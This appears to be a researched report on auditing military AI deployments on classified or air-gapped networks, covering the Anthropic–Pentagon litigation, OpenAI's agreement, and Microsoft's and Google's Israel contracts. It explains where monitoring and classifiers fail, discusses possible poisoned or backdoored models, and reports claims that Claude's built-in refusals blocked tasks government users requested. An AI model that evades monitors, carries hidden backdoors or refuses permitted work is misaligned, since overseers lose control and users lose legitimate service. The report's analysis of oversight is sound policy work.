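# Outside observation and audit of military AI systems that cannot be inspected as they run

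## What does it mean to audit a military AI system, and why can it often not be inspected as it runs?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to summarize intelligence, plan operations, propose targets and steer weapons. Much of this work now runs on large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that companies first built for the public. By public accounts, the first such model inside American classified systems was Anthropic's Claude. It became available in late 2024 on a platform run by the defense contractor Palantir, for work classified up to "secret", according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) has since turned to many more suppliers. Neither the suppliers nor the public can usually see what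 the models do once they are running on classified systems.

Auditing a military AI system means gaining access to its records, the system itself and the people who used it, and checking them against a stated rule. The rule matters as much as the access, because without one, someone who reads a year of logs can describe what happened but cannot report a breach. An audit right is an entitlement to make this check that can be enforced under a contract or statute, unlike an invitation, which the host can withdraw.

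### Testing, monitoring, observation and audit

Suppose an army uses a model to propose buildings to strike, and its rules require an officer to examine the evidence for each building before approving it. Before the army uses the model, testers run it on cases whose right answers they already know and count the errors. The error rate for those cases is of little help in predicting what officers will ask the model next year, or how the rate will change once the enemy starts disguising its depots.

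Monitoring is the automatic collection of figures while the system works, such as the number of proposals per hour and how long each one stays on the screen. If the typical approval time across thousands of cases falls to ten seconds, monitoring will show the drop but not the reason for it. In observation, a person watches the officer, either in the room or over a live feed. An observer might notice that the officer never opens the imagery, or opens it on a second screen that the monitoring software does not cover. But an observer can follow only a few cases, and people tend to take more care when they know someone is watching.

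After a strike, auditors can reconstruct which version of the model proposed it, on what evidence, and who approved it. This is too late to prevent that strike, and it is possible only if someone kept the records.

The Pentagon does its own testing, and Congress has told it to do more. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense authorization act, describes a Pentagon team that has until June 2027 to write a standard assessment framework for AI models. Assessments of major systems are due in January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, excluding those still in research or testing. The commentary notes that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

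### Who examines whom

In government purchasing, an "audit right" is the customer's right to examine the supplier. The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* has one section on monitoring contractors' business systems and another on reviewing the defense audit agencies. AI purchasing has followed the same pattern. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* summarizes a clause drafted in March 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies. The clause would require contractors to disclose every AI system they used on a job, enable oversight by government officials and report security incidents within 72 hours.

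It is harder to settle whether someone outside the military chain of command may examine how the military uses the product. That outsider could be the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts it, a public oversight body, an independent auditor or a foreign inspector. Each would check that use against a different rule, such as a contract for the developer, the law for an oversight body or a treaty for a foreign inspector.

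A developer auditing a government has less leverage than a government auditing a developer, which can withhold payment. The developer can stop selling, but that does little about a copy of the model already running on the government's servers. The developer also isn't a neutral examiner, since a fault in its own model might have caused a mistaken strike.

### "Any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the rule that a supplier could check against, in a memo to senior leaders titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a vendor's list of things its customers may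 not do. Anthropic would not drop two of its prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

An auditor's findings can depend on which standard the auditor applies. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A capable model could combine these records into a picture of anybody's life. An auditor applying Anthropic's red line might report this as a breach, while one applying "any lawful use" would have to report no breach if the purchases and the analysis were legal.

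The Pentagon's standard has serious arguments in its favor. Legislatures and courts are supposed to set the limits on armed forces, and a senior official complained that negotiating individual uses with a vendor was unworkable because so many cases near the red lines were unclear. But Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to work out what illegal surveillance of Americans means, which is a problem for both standards. If the law is as hard to interpret as the vendor's policy, an audit against the law depends heavily on whose interpretation the auditor must accept. Inside the Pentagon, that is normally the interpretation of the government's own lawyers.

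Nothing in the memo's public text forbids outside audit. The phrase "any lawful use" covers what the military may do with a model and doesn't address who may inspect it. Still, the memo's priorities discourage checks of any kind. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where "blockers" must go, set up a monthly board with power to waive requirements that are not in statute, and told officials to measure speed of deployment. New models are to reach users within 30 days of public release, so the Pentagon could replace a model many times before the first assessments ordered by Congress are due. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what people intend, and Hegseth accepts in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

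The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause carrying out Hegseth's order. The GSA proposed similar wording in a March draft, which gave the government a license "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred a system from refusing requests based on the vendor's own policies. The June version drops both provisions, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. That clause covers the GSA's contracts and does not change Hegseth's order.

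### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported that Oracle joined a few hours after the others. Oracle (2026) gave the condition as "for lawful use".

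It is hard to tell whether these variations in wording matter, because most of the contracts are secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing. They include one contract for a classified deployment, OpenAI's. Even released papers can leave the terms in doubt. One version of an OpenAI agreement calls for "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had rejected this wording, which the executed contract does not contain.

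The agreements cover two kinds of network, those at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon assigns Impact Levels to cloud environments according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is for controlled but unclassified information, and the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, runs at that level. Level 6 is for information up to secret. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains that Level 7 is for top secret and other highly sensitive material. The levels concern data protection, so authorization at Level 7 is not evidence that a model's answers are right or that anyone has checked how people use them. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had authorization when the Pentagon made its announcement.

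The list of eight seems not to have changed since. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified portal on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic remains excluded. A California judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk was unlawful (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had by then moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Purchasing terms may change again, because in June President Trump gave the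 Pentagon 120 days to revise its procurement processes so that it can take on new models faster (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*).

### The path of one request

An analyst on a secret network at a command headquarters might ask an AI system to list warehouses near a port that could hold missiles. Contracts differ in who keeps which record, so the division of records described next is typical rather than documented.

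The analyst types the question into an application built by an integrator, a contractor that fits another company's model into a military system. Palantir's Maven is the best-known case. Breaking Defense (2026) described Claude as part of the Maven toolkit, and Maven users have since switched to models from OpenAI and xAI. The application searches military databases, attaches the reports it finds, adds standing instructions that the analyst never sees, and sends all of this to the model. The integrator's software can therefore keep the fullest technical record: the question, the attached reports, the instructions, the version of the model and the reply. The contract determines whether the integrator's staff may read that record.

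The model runs on a cloud host's servers inside the classified network. The host can see when a request arrived, which account sent it, and how much computing it took. The host's disks may also hold the text of requests and answers, but the customer normally controls who can open it. The developer, which delivered the model weeks or months earlier, has the training records and its own test results, but on a sealed network it doesn't receive the requests or the answers. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run it, the developer may not know that the military is using it.

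The analyst receives the model's reply, strikes out two warehouses and sends the rest of the list up the chain of command. What the analyst doubted or ignored is kept only in memory and perhaps in an edited document. The commander has the decision, the legal advice, the other intelligence and the result of the strike, but may not know that a model helped produce the list.

So two or more companies separate the people who know how the model was made from the people who know what came of its answer. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on January 3, 2026, an Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the operation had involved Claude. Scientific American reports that the question alone caused alarm at the Pentagon, though Anthropic disputed that the question was meant to express disapproval of any particular operation.

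### Four obstacles, and what a legal right could do about each

Access, speed, disconnection and opacity each prevent live inspection for a separate reason. A legal right could remove only the lack of access outright.

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so nobody outside can log in or receive data from it. According to the news site AIChief, an Anthropic executive, Ramasamy, told a court that once Claude runs on such a system under a contractor's management, the company loses all access and has no remote kill switch. In a later filing, Anthropic added that it has no visibility either, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying this because the government was accusing it of being able to disrupt military operations, but the claim is consistent with how an air gap works. Outsiders lack a connection and permission, but people inside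 the network can open whatever logs exist there. A law or contract could oblige them to admit an outsider with a security clearance or to hand over a copy. The executive branch decides who gets a clearance, so the law or contract would have to cover clearance too.

Even insiders cannot keep up with the speed of these systems. Over five months, 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil and generated "tens of millions" of prompts, according to the War Department. If that means 30 million, it comes to about 200,000 a day, and reading each for one minute would occupy more than 400 people working full time. Most of those prompts are presumably paperwork. The time pressure is worse when lives depend on the answer. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems reportedly generate massive lists of targets for a human operator to approve, and Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control argues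 that this essentially automates targeting despite the human approval. Permission to watch would not give an auditor enough time to review everything, but a right to complete records would help, because an auditor can draw a sample and go through it slowly. Forcing the military to slow down would limit how it uses these systems, which is a much bigger demand than a right to audit them.

A military AI system can lose contact with its operator when the model runs on a device in the field, which engineers call edge deployment. An enemy may jam a drone's radio link, or the drone may stop transmitting to avoid detection. US policy allows a weapon to keep operating while disconnected. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Basumallik and colleagues, citing Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, write that a person can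 meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously. The operator may see no more of the rest of the flight than a distant auditor does.

Even when jamming cuts the link to a military AI system, a law can require the system to keep a record. In the summer, Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense act would require the Pentagon to give controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of target selection data and logic. It was uncertain then whether the draft would pass, and the president had just told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Even with a recorder on board, a drone that explodes on its target destroys the data unless it has already transmitted them.

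Even without the other obstacles, the model would still be opaque. A language model computes its answer from billions of numerical settings that were produced by training, not chosen individually by programmers. An inspector could copy every setting and log every step of the arithmetic behind the analyst's request, and still not find the reason a certain warehouse made the list. If asked for its reason, the model generates more text, which may not match the computation. Human judgment is opaque too, but an investigator can question an officer under oath, and the officer can go to prison for lying.

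Nobody knows how to extract an explanation from the model, so the law cannot require one. The law can instead secure permission to run the same model again on altered inputs, for example with one intelligence report removed, to see whether the warehouse drops off the list. This works only if someone has kept the exact version of the model, the standing instructions and the attached reports. New models are due in service within 30 days of release, so the version the analyst used may be gone by the time an auditor arrives.

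## What can a company see of how a military uses its product?

A company that runs its own AI model for ordinary customers can see a good deal of what they do with it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the usual arrangement for Claude in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and stop it in real time, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. Only the real-time safeguards let the company observe a customer's conduct, and Anthropic cannot run them on a classified network. The model keeps its training there and the usage policy remains in the contract, so the company still has some influence over use it cannot see.

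### What Anthropic swore it could not do

Much of the public evidence about Anthropic's access comes from one witness, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. He had worked with the Pentagon on integrating Claude since 2024 and gave Lin written declarations in March 2026. In them, he responded to the technical reasons the Pentagon had given in court for considering the company a supply chain risk.

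Ramasamy denied that Anthropic had access or a kill switch on air-gapped networks, and stated that it had never been able to make Claude stop working for the military. The company also cannot change a model on its own initiative once the model is running inside a secure government system, and the model does not change or degrade by itself. Anthropic does supply new versions, but the Pentagon tested the June and November 2025 versions extensively before using them.

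Ramasamy was more general about the prompts that military users type, stating that Anthropic has no access to the model "as deployed or used" by government customers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which its lawyers filed with a federal appeals court in Washington on April 22, is more specific. The lawyers wrote that once Claude supports military operations through a partner's platform, Anthropic cannot operate or read any classifier (a smaller program that labels inputs or outputs as forbidden or allowed) or other monitoring tool around the model. Anthropic also cannot enforce its usage policy there and has no "direct visibility into how the model is being used", so it does not see the prompts.

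The word "direct" does not rule out indirect information, such as a complaint passed on by a partner or an invoice showing that use has doubled. Ramasamy recalled hearing only praise for Claude's performance from government customers before the dispute. But a customer could be very happy with the product while breaking the terms.

Anthropic had security clearances but still needed the Pentagon's invitation to get access. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency had granted top secret clearances to Anthropic's facility and personnel. A clearance makes people eligible to receive secrets, but the Pentagon still decides whom to let in and what to show them. Under Secretary Emil Michael later raised the possibility of cleared Anthropic engineers working on a deployed model. Anthropic answered that only the Pentagon could give them that access, and that they would work under the Pentagon's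 oversight.

The Pentagon had as strong a motive to disprove these statements as Anthropic had to make them, but in March it made little effort to do so. Michael's reply did not dispute Ramasamy's statements. The government's lawyer told Lin that he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could update its products without the Pentagon's consent, and that the Pentagon was auditing the company to find out whether that risk existed.

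### The case for an "operational veto"

Besides a hidden switch, the Pentagon was concerned about updates. Its acquisition chief and chief information officer wrote that by "maintaining the ability and necessity to continuously update the product", Anthropic had the potential to subvert it. In a risk memo, Michael also argued that a developer with bad intentions could poison the data that a model learns from. The military would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with concealed biases or back doors.

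An air gap doesn't protect against this, because the harm would already be in the model at delivery. Anthropic replied that the government tests every model before deployment and that all large language models are opaque. Both points are fair, though testing is a weak safeguard against a flaw designed to stay hidden. They also apply to every other supplier on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon has not labeled any of those suppliers a saboteur because its models are opaque.

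Michael's phrase "operational veto" referred to the contract. He wrote that Anthropic was trying to give itself a veto over military operations by insisting on restrictive terms, and that it had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later attributed the second claim to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies having asked for any approval role and says it offered contract language that disclaimed one. Lin took the episode to mean that the company might waive its restrictions in particular circumstances.

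An officer who had to phone the company for an exception in the middle of an operation would see the requirement as close to a veto, whatever the company intended. The call would also show the company how its product was being used, since the officer could hardly ask for a waiver without describing the operation. Of all the arrangements that came up in the dispute, this one would have told Anthropic the most about how the military wanted to use Claude near the company's red lines, and the Pentagon found it the most offensive.

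The Pentagon also objected to questions. In his memo, Michael faulted Anthropic because its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later said he meant a remark by one unnamed executive to a software vendor, apparently the inquiry to Palantir after the capture of Maduro. He identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that questioning and raising concerns were signs of subversive tendencies. Lin called it an "Orwellian notion" that a company could be branded a potential saboteur for expressing disagreement.

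Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of the Pentagon's complaint. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the administration, Thayer says that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This version does not assume sabotage. A commander who is unsure whether a tool will work tomorrow has to plan for the possibility that it won't, whether the doubt comes from a contract dispute or a technical fault.

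### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts.

Lin's case concerned section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On March 26 she granted a preliminary injunction, a stage at which a judge decides only who is likely to win. She found that nothing in the Pentagon's record except Michael's memo supported the conclusion that Anthropic could access its models after they were deployed on national security systems. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and saw no reason to infer future sabotage from a company's open insistence on its terms. On the evidence before her, Anthropic had fought for contractual limits because it had no technical means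 of stopping uses it disagreed with once it handed over the product.

These findings on access rest on declarations that the government did not answer. They are good evidence of what the Pentagon was able or willing to contest in March, but weaker evidence of what an engineer would find on the servers. In April, Michael filed a further declaration describing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery.

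Both sides later agreed that Lin could make a final decision on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the summer hearing for the legal publication Lawfare. She ruled for Anthropic on August 27. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) quotes her conclusion that the measures were "illegal and baseless", although the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". The government had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and Weinger reported that it was expected to appeal the August ruling too.

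The second designation rests on section 4713 of title 41, and challenges to it go straight to a federal appeals court, here the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's August ruling did not settle this case. The government told the court in September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", as quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

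On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. The judges also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

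None of the reasons Stanciuc reports requires Anthropic to have access to the Pentagon's networks. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority also worried about the model itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", and dissented in September.

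The fact that Anthropic could not see or access the deployed model persuaded one court, but the company still lost in the other. It had built its refusals into Claude before delivery, and they kept working where it could not observe them. During the negotiations, Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case where the company's restrictions had obstructed a military operation. He may have been right, since a refused request doesn't necessarily delay an operation. But Anthropic does not find out when Claude refuses an officer's request on a sealed network.

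### A strike the company could not account for

When a company can't see how a military uses its product, it also can't tell the public what part the product played when something goes badly wrong. In June 2026 Amodei faced questions about an American strike that had hit a school in Minab, Iran, at a time when the Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude. He said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

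Amodei's answer is consistent with what his company had told two courts. It also means that his statement about the human decision describes how the system is supposed to work, because a company that cannot see the deployment cannot confirm that its model proposed a particular target or that an officer examined the evidence for it. If Claude did contribute to the error, Anthropic would have to learn how from the Pentagon, Palantir or the press before it could correct the model.

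### What Microsoft found in its own books

Microsoft was better placed to answer similar questions about Israel in 2025. The Israeli Ministry of Defense was a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage, computing and AI services. Azure runs in Microsoft's own data centers, so the company measures how much each customer uses and can turn a service off.

After press reports and employee protests about the war in Gaza, Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to find more facts. They interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. *Microsoft statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza*, published in May 2025, said the company had found no evidence to date that anyone had used Azure or its AI technologies to target or harm people in Gaza.

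Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, nor could it see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. These are large gaps, because an army is likely to keep its most sensitive work on its own machines. Microsoft put less emphasis on the limits of interviewing a supplier's staff. Interviews reveal only what the staff know, and a customer who is doing something the supplier forbids has good reason not to tell them.

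Less than three months later, *'A million calls an hour'* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), a Guardian investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Sources told the reporters the material had helped to prepare airstrikes. Leaked Microsoft files indicated that about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data was stored on the company's servers in the Netherlands, with a smaller amount in Ireland.

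Microsoft opened a second review in August, under the law firm Covington & Burling and with technical help from an independent consultancy. Its president, Brad Smith, reported the first results on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). Smith wrote that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened the ministry's content because the company had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, namely the ministry's use of AI services and its use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions of a unit in the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

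Microsoft presumably still had the spring's bills and emails in the summer. But by then journalists had named a unit, a country and a type of data, so the reviewers knew which records to pull and what a suspicious figure would look like. Microsoft's records were good enough to corroborate an outside accusation, but they had not led the company to make one itself. Without the leaks, the May finding might still stand.

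Microsoft also could not tell from the records what was in the files, since the storage bill for 11,500 terabytes is the same whether they hold intercepted calls or satellite images. Smith could therefore confirm only "elements" of the reporting, and Microsoft acted without full proof. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. A customer that has warning can move its data before the supplier finishes investigating, and the new supplier has no history of the account.

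### Google and Project Nimbus

Under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that Israel awarded in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israeli government bodies, including the Ministry of Defense. Google has long said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that its usage policies apply to it.

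Drawing on internal documents, Biddle (2025), in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus*, reported that before signing the contract Google expected to be unable to monitor fully what Israel did with the technology. Google also could not restrict which kinds of services and information the state moved to the cloud. The company was to form a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information that the state could not share with the company as a whole. An auditor needs to be able to report findings, but these employees could not pass this information on to Google's compliance staff.

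Davies and Abraham later reported in the Guardian's *Revealed: Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret 'wink' to sidestep legal orders* (2025) that the contract bars both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if its use breaks their terms of service. The Israeli officials who drafted this apparently foresaw the kind of pressure that moved Microsoft. The full contract is not public, so this account relies on leaked documents and unnamed sources. If the reports are right, Google could discover a breach but have no contractual power to do more than complain.

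### Would read-only records escape the dilemma?

Because Microsoft ran the servers, it could enforce its terms and, to some extent, check whether they were followed. A military that depends on a supplier for operations has reason to fear a supplier that can do both, and Nimbus suggests that a determined customer will insist on a contract that prevents enforcement. Anthropic had no such control over the Pentagon, so it could not find out whether the Pentagon followed Anthropic's terms. The military may see the access a company needs for an audit as a threat, but without that access the company has to take compliance on trust.

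A company can see how its product is used without being able to control it, although the two abilities usually come together because the same administrator's account can often do both. Suppose the Pentagon kept logs of Claude's use and gave Anthropic a copy every three months. The copy would not give Anthropic access to the network, so the company could not use it to alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic also could not delay the operations in the logs, because they would already be over. This would answer both the fear of remote interference and the complaint about an approval role, since nobody would be waiting for Anthropic's permission.

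It would not address poisoned training data or refusals that the developer builds in before delivery. The Pentagon might even benefit from a log of refusals, because it would help both sides find cases in which Claude had failed its users.

Secrecy is a harder objection. The analyst's request for warehouses near a port, with the intelligence reports attached, is itself secret, and three months of such requests would show what the military was looking for. Section 4713's definition of supply chain risk includes the danger of someone "extract[ing] data" from a system so as to "surveil" it. A handover the Pentagon had agreed to would hardly be covert or malicious, but the wording shows that Congress was worried about information leaving military systems as well as about sabotage. Read-only access is therefore not necessarily harmless.

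The military could give the company thinner records, like those Microsoft's reviewers used, which show dates, volumes, accounts and types of service but no content. Whether these are enough depends on the red line. Mass surveillance tends to leave a large trace, as it did in the Netherlands, and millions of similar requests about individuals would stand out in a usage log. But Anthropic's red line concerns surveillance of Americans, and the volume would look the same if the people were foreigners. For fully autonomous weapons, thin records are nearly useless. A request that feeds an autonomous strike may look just like one whose answer an officer checks for an hour, and any record of the officer's approval is in the integrator's software or the commander's files. The military has the most reason to withhold the records that could show whether the people were Americans or whether an officer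 checked the answer.

Knowing how its product is used also gives a supplier leverage, even when it has no technical control. A company that found a breach in the logs could protest, go to the press or decline to renew the contract. It could also withhold the next version of its model, and Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days makes the Pentagon more dependent on regular deliveries. Michael treated a single question from an executive as part of a hostile posture, so he would probably not want that executive to have three months of logs.

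Anthropic did not ask for such records when it listed the gentler measures the Pentagon could have taken. It suggested acceptance criteria, limits on particular missions, operational controls, or buying from another company. None of these would have let Anthropic see more of how the military used its product. The omission was sensible because the case was about whether the company was a threat, and any further visibility might have counted against it.

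Read-only records would therefore remove the Pentagon's concern that a supplier might interfere with a running system, a concern Lin found baseless. The Pentagon could still object to what a supplier might learn and what it might then do. Both objections are stronger against a developer with products to sell and public positions to defend than against a cleared reader who has neither. That reader could tell the developer whether a breach had occurred without passing on the target list.

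## What could company staff placed inside the military check?

Under OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, the cleared readers would be OpenAI's own employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the deal on February 27, 2026, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. The deal appears to give a supplier more access to a classified deployment than any other agreement that is at least partly public.

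### Cloud, contract and people

The fullest account of the terms is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on February 28 and updated on March 2. OpenAI's three red lines prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company relies on three layers of protection.

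The first layer is technical. The models run only in the cloud, within a safety stack of filters, monitoring tools and trained refusals that OpenAI operates. OpenAI doesn't supply versions for drones or other edge devices, or versions without safety training. The second layer is the contract, which permits "all lawful purposes" but sets limits, most of them tied to existing law and Pentagon policy. The third layer is people. Forward-deployed engineers with security clearances work at the customer's site and help it use the product, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

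OpenAI wrote that this architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, including by running and updating classifiers. In a LinkedIn statement quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, it added that the contract commits to giving it "visibility into how models are being used". If both statements hold, OpenAI has something close to an audit right. But both were forecasts, and at the time *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) described the technical systems behind the red lines as ones OpenAI planned to build.

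Within three days, OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the surveillance rule that staff would use in their checks. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for analyzing data that the government buys. After a public backlash, they added that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased data. On paper, that is stricter than current law. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement.

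These terms may have changed again when OpenAI joined the wider set of agreements on May 1. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth whether the company's contract language had changed since February. Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the permission for "lawful operational use".

### What the contract papers add

The Intercept obtained a February 27 amendment for OpenAI's classified deployment, which confirms that the engineers are part of the deal. Biddle reports that OpenAI will embed them to help government employees set up and use the system, and that they can go to "warfighting support settings including, but not limited to, combatant commands". Those commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or in a field such as cyber operations, so some engineers could work close to real targeting decisions.

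The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It might entitle OpenAI to read logs and question users, or it might equally set out how the Pentagon oversees OpenAI. Oversight clauses in government contracts usually cover the government's oversight of the contractor.

None of the released papers on Google or xAI has such a section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the difference may only reflect what the government had handed over by September. Press reports suggest that Google accepted weaker terms in April. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which relies on reporting by The Information, says Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike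 deal* (2026) says Google must also help adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own.

All four companies that signed prototype contracts in 2025, including Anthropic, could receive briefings on the Pentagon's "operational missions and threats" to guide their development work. Company staff could learn from these briefings what the military wants a model for. But the Pentagon chooses what the briefings cover, and a description of intended uses is poor evidence of how the military actually uses the model.

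The papers also started the dispute over refusals. A contract version labeled P00003 requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". On February 6, both sides signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI had agreed to a version of P00003. When Biddle asked the government's lawyer whether the text with this phrase was the executed contract, the lawyer said it was, then retracted that within hours. Days later the lawyer wrote that it was not the final version and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no date.

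A Pentagon spokesman backed OpenAI's account that the phrase was cut during drafting, saying that no active contract with the company contains it. That is plausible, since negotiators often strike out wording. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is labeled a draft. The February 27 amendment keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the text beneath it is redacted. Neither side appears to have published the correct document since.

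Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that seldom refuse. A refusal leaves a record in the log that somebody asked for something doubtful. If the model rarely refuses, company staff must depend more on the classifiers to detect such requests.

### What a classifier can detect

A classifier reads some or all of the text that reaches the model with an officer's request, and often the model's answer. It scores how closely the text resembles the examples of forbidden use its developers trained it on. If the score passes a threshold, the software either blocks the request or lets it through and records an alert. A more elaborate monitor can also add up one account's scores over weeks.

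Classifiers can work well when the misuse is visible in the words of a request. A request to rank the residents of an American city by their political loyalty would be easy to catch. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, makes the best argument for classifiers in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post on the blog Windows on Theory. Barak concedes that no set of safeguards is perfect, but argues that because mass surveillance happens on a large scale, a monitor can miss many individual requests and still stop the program.

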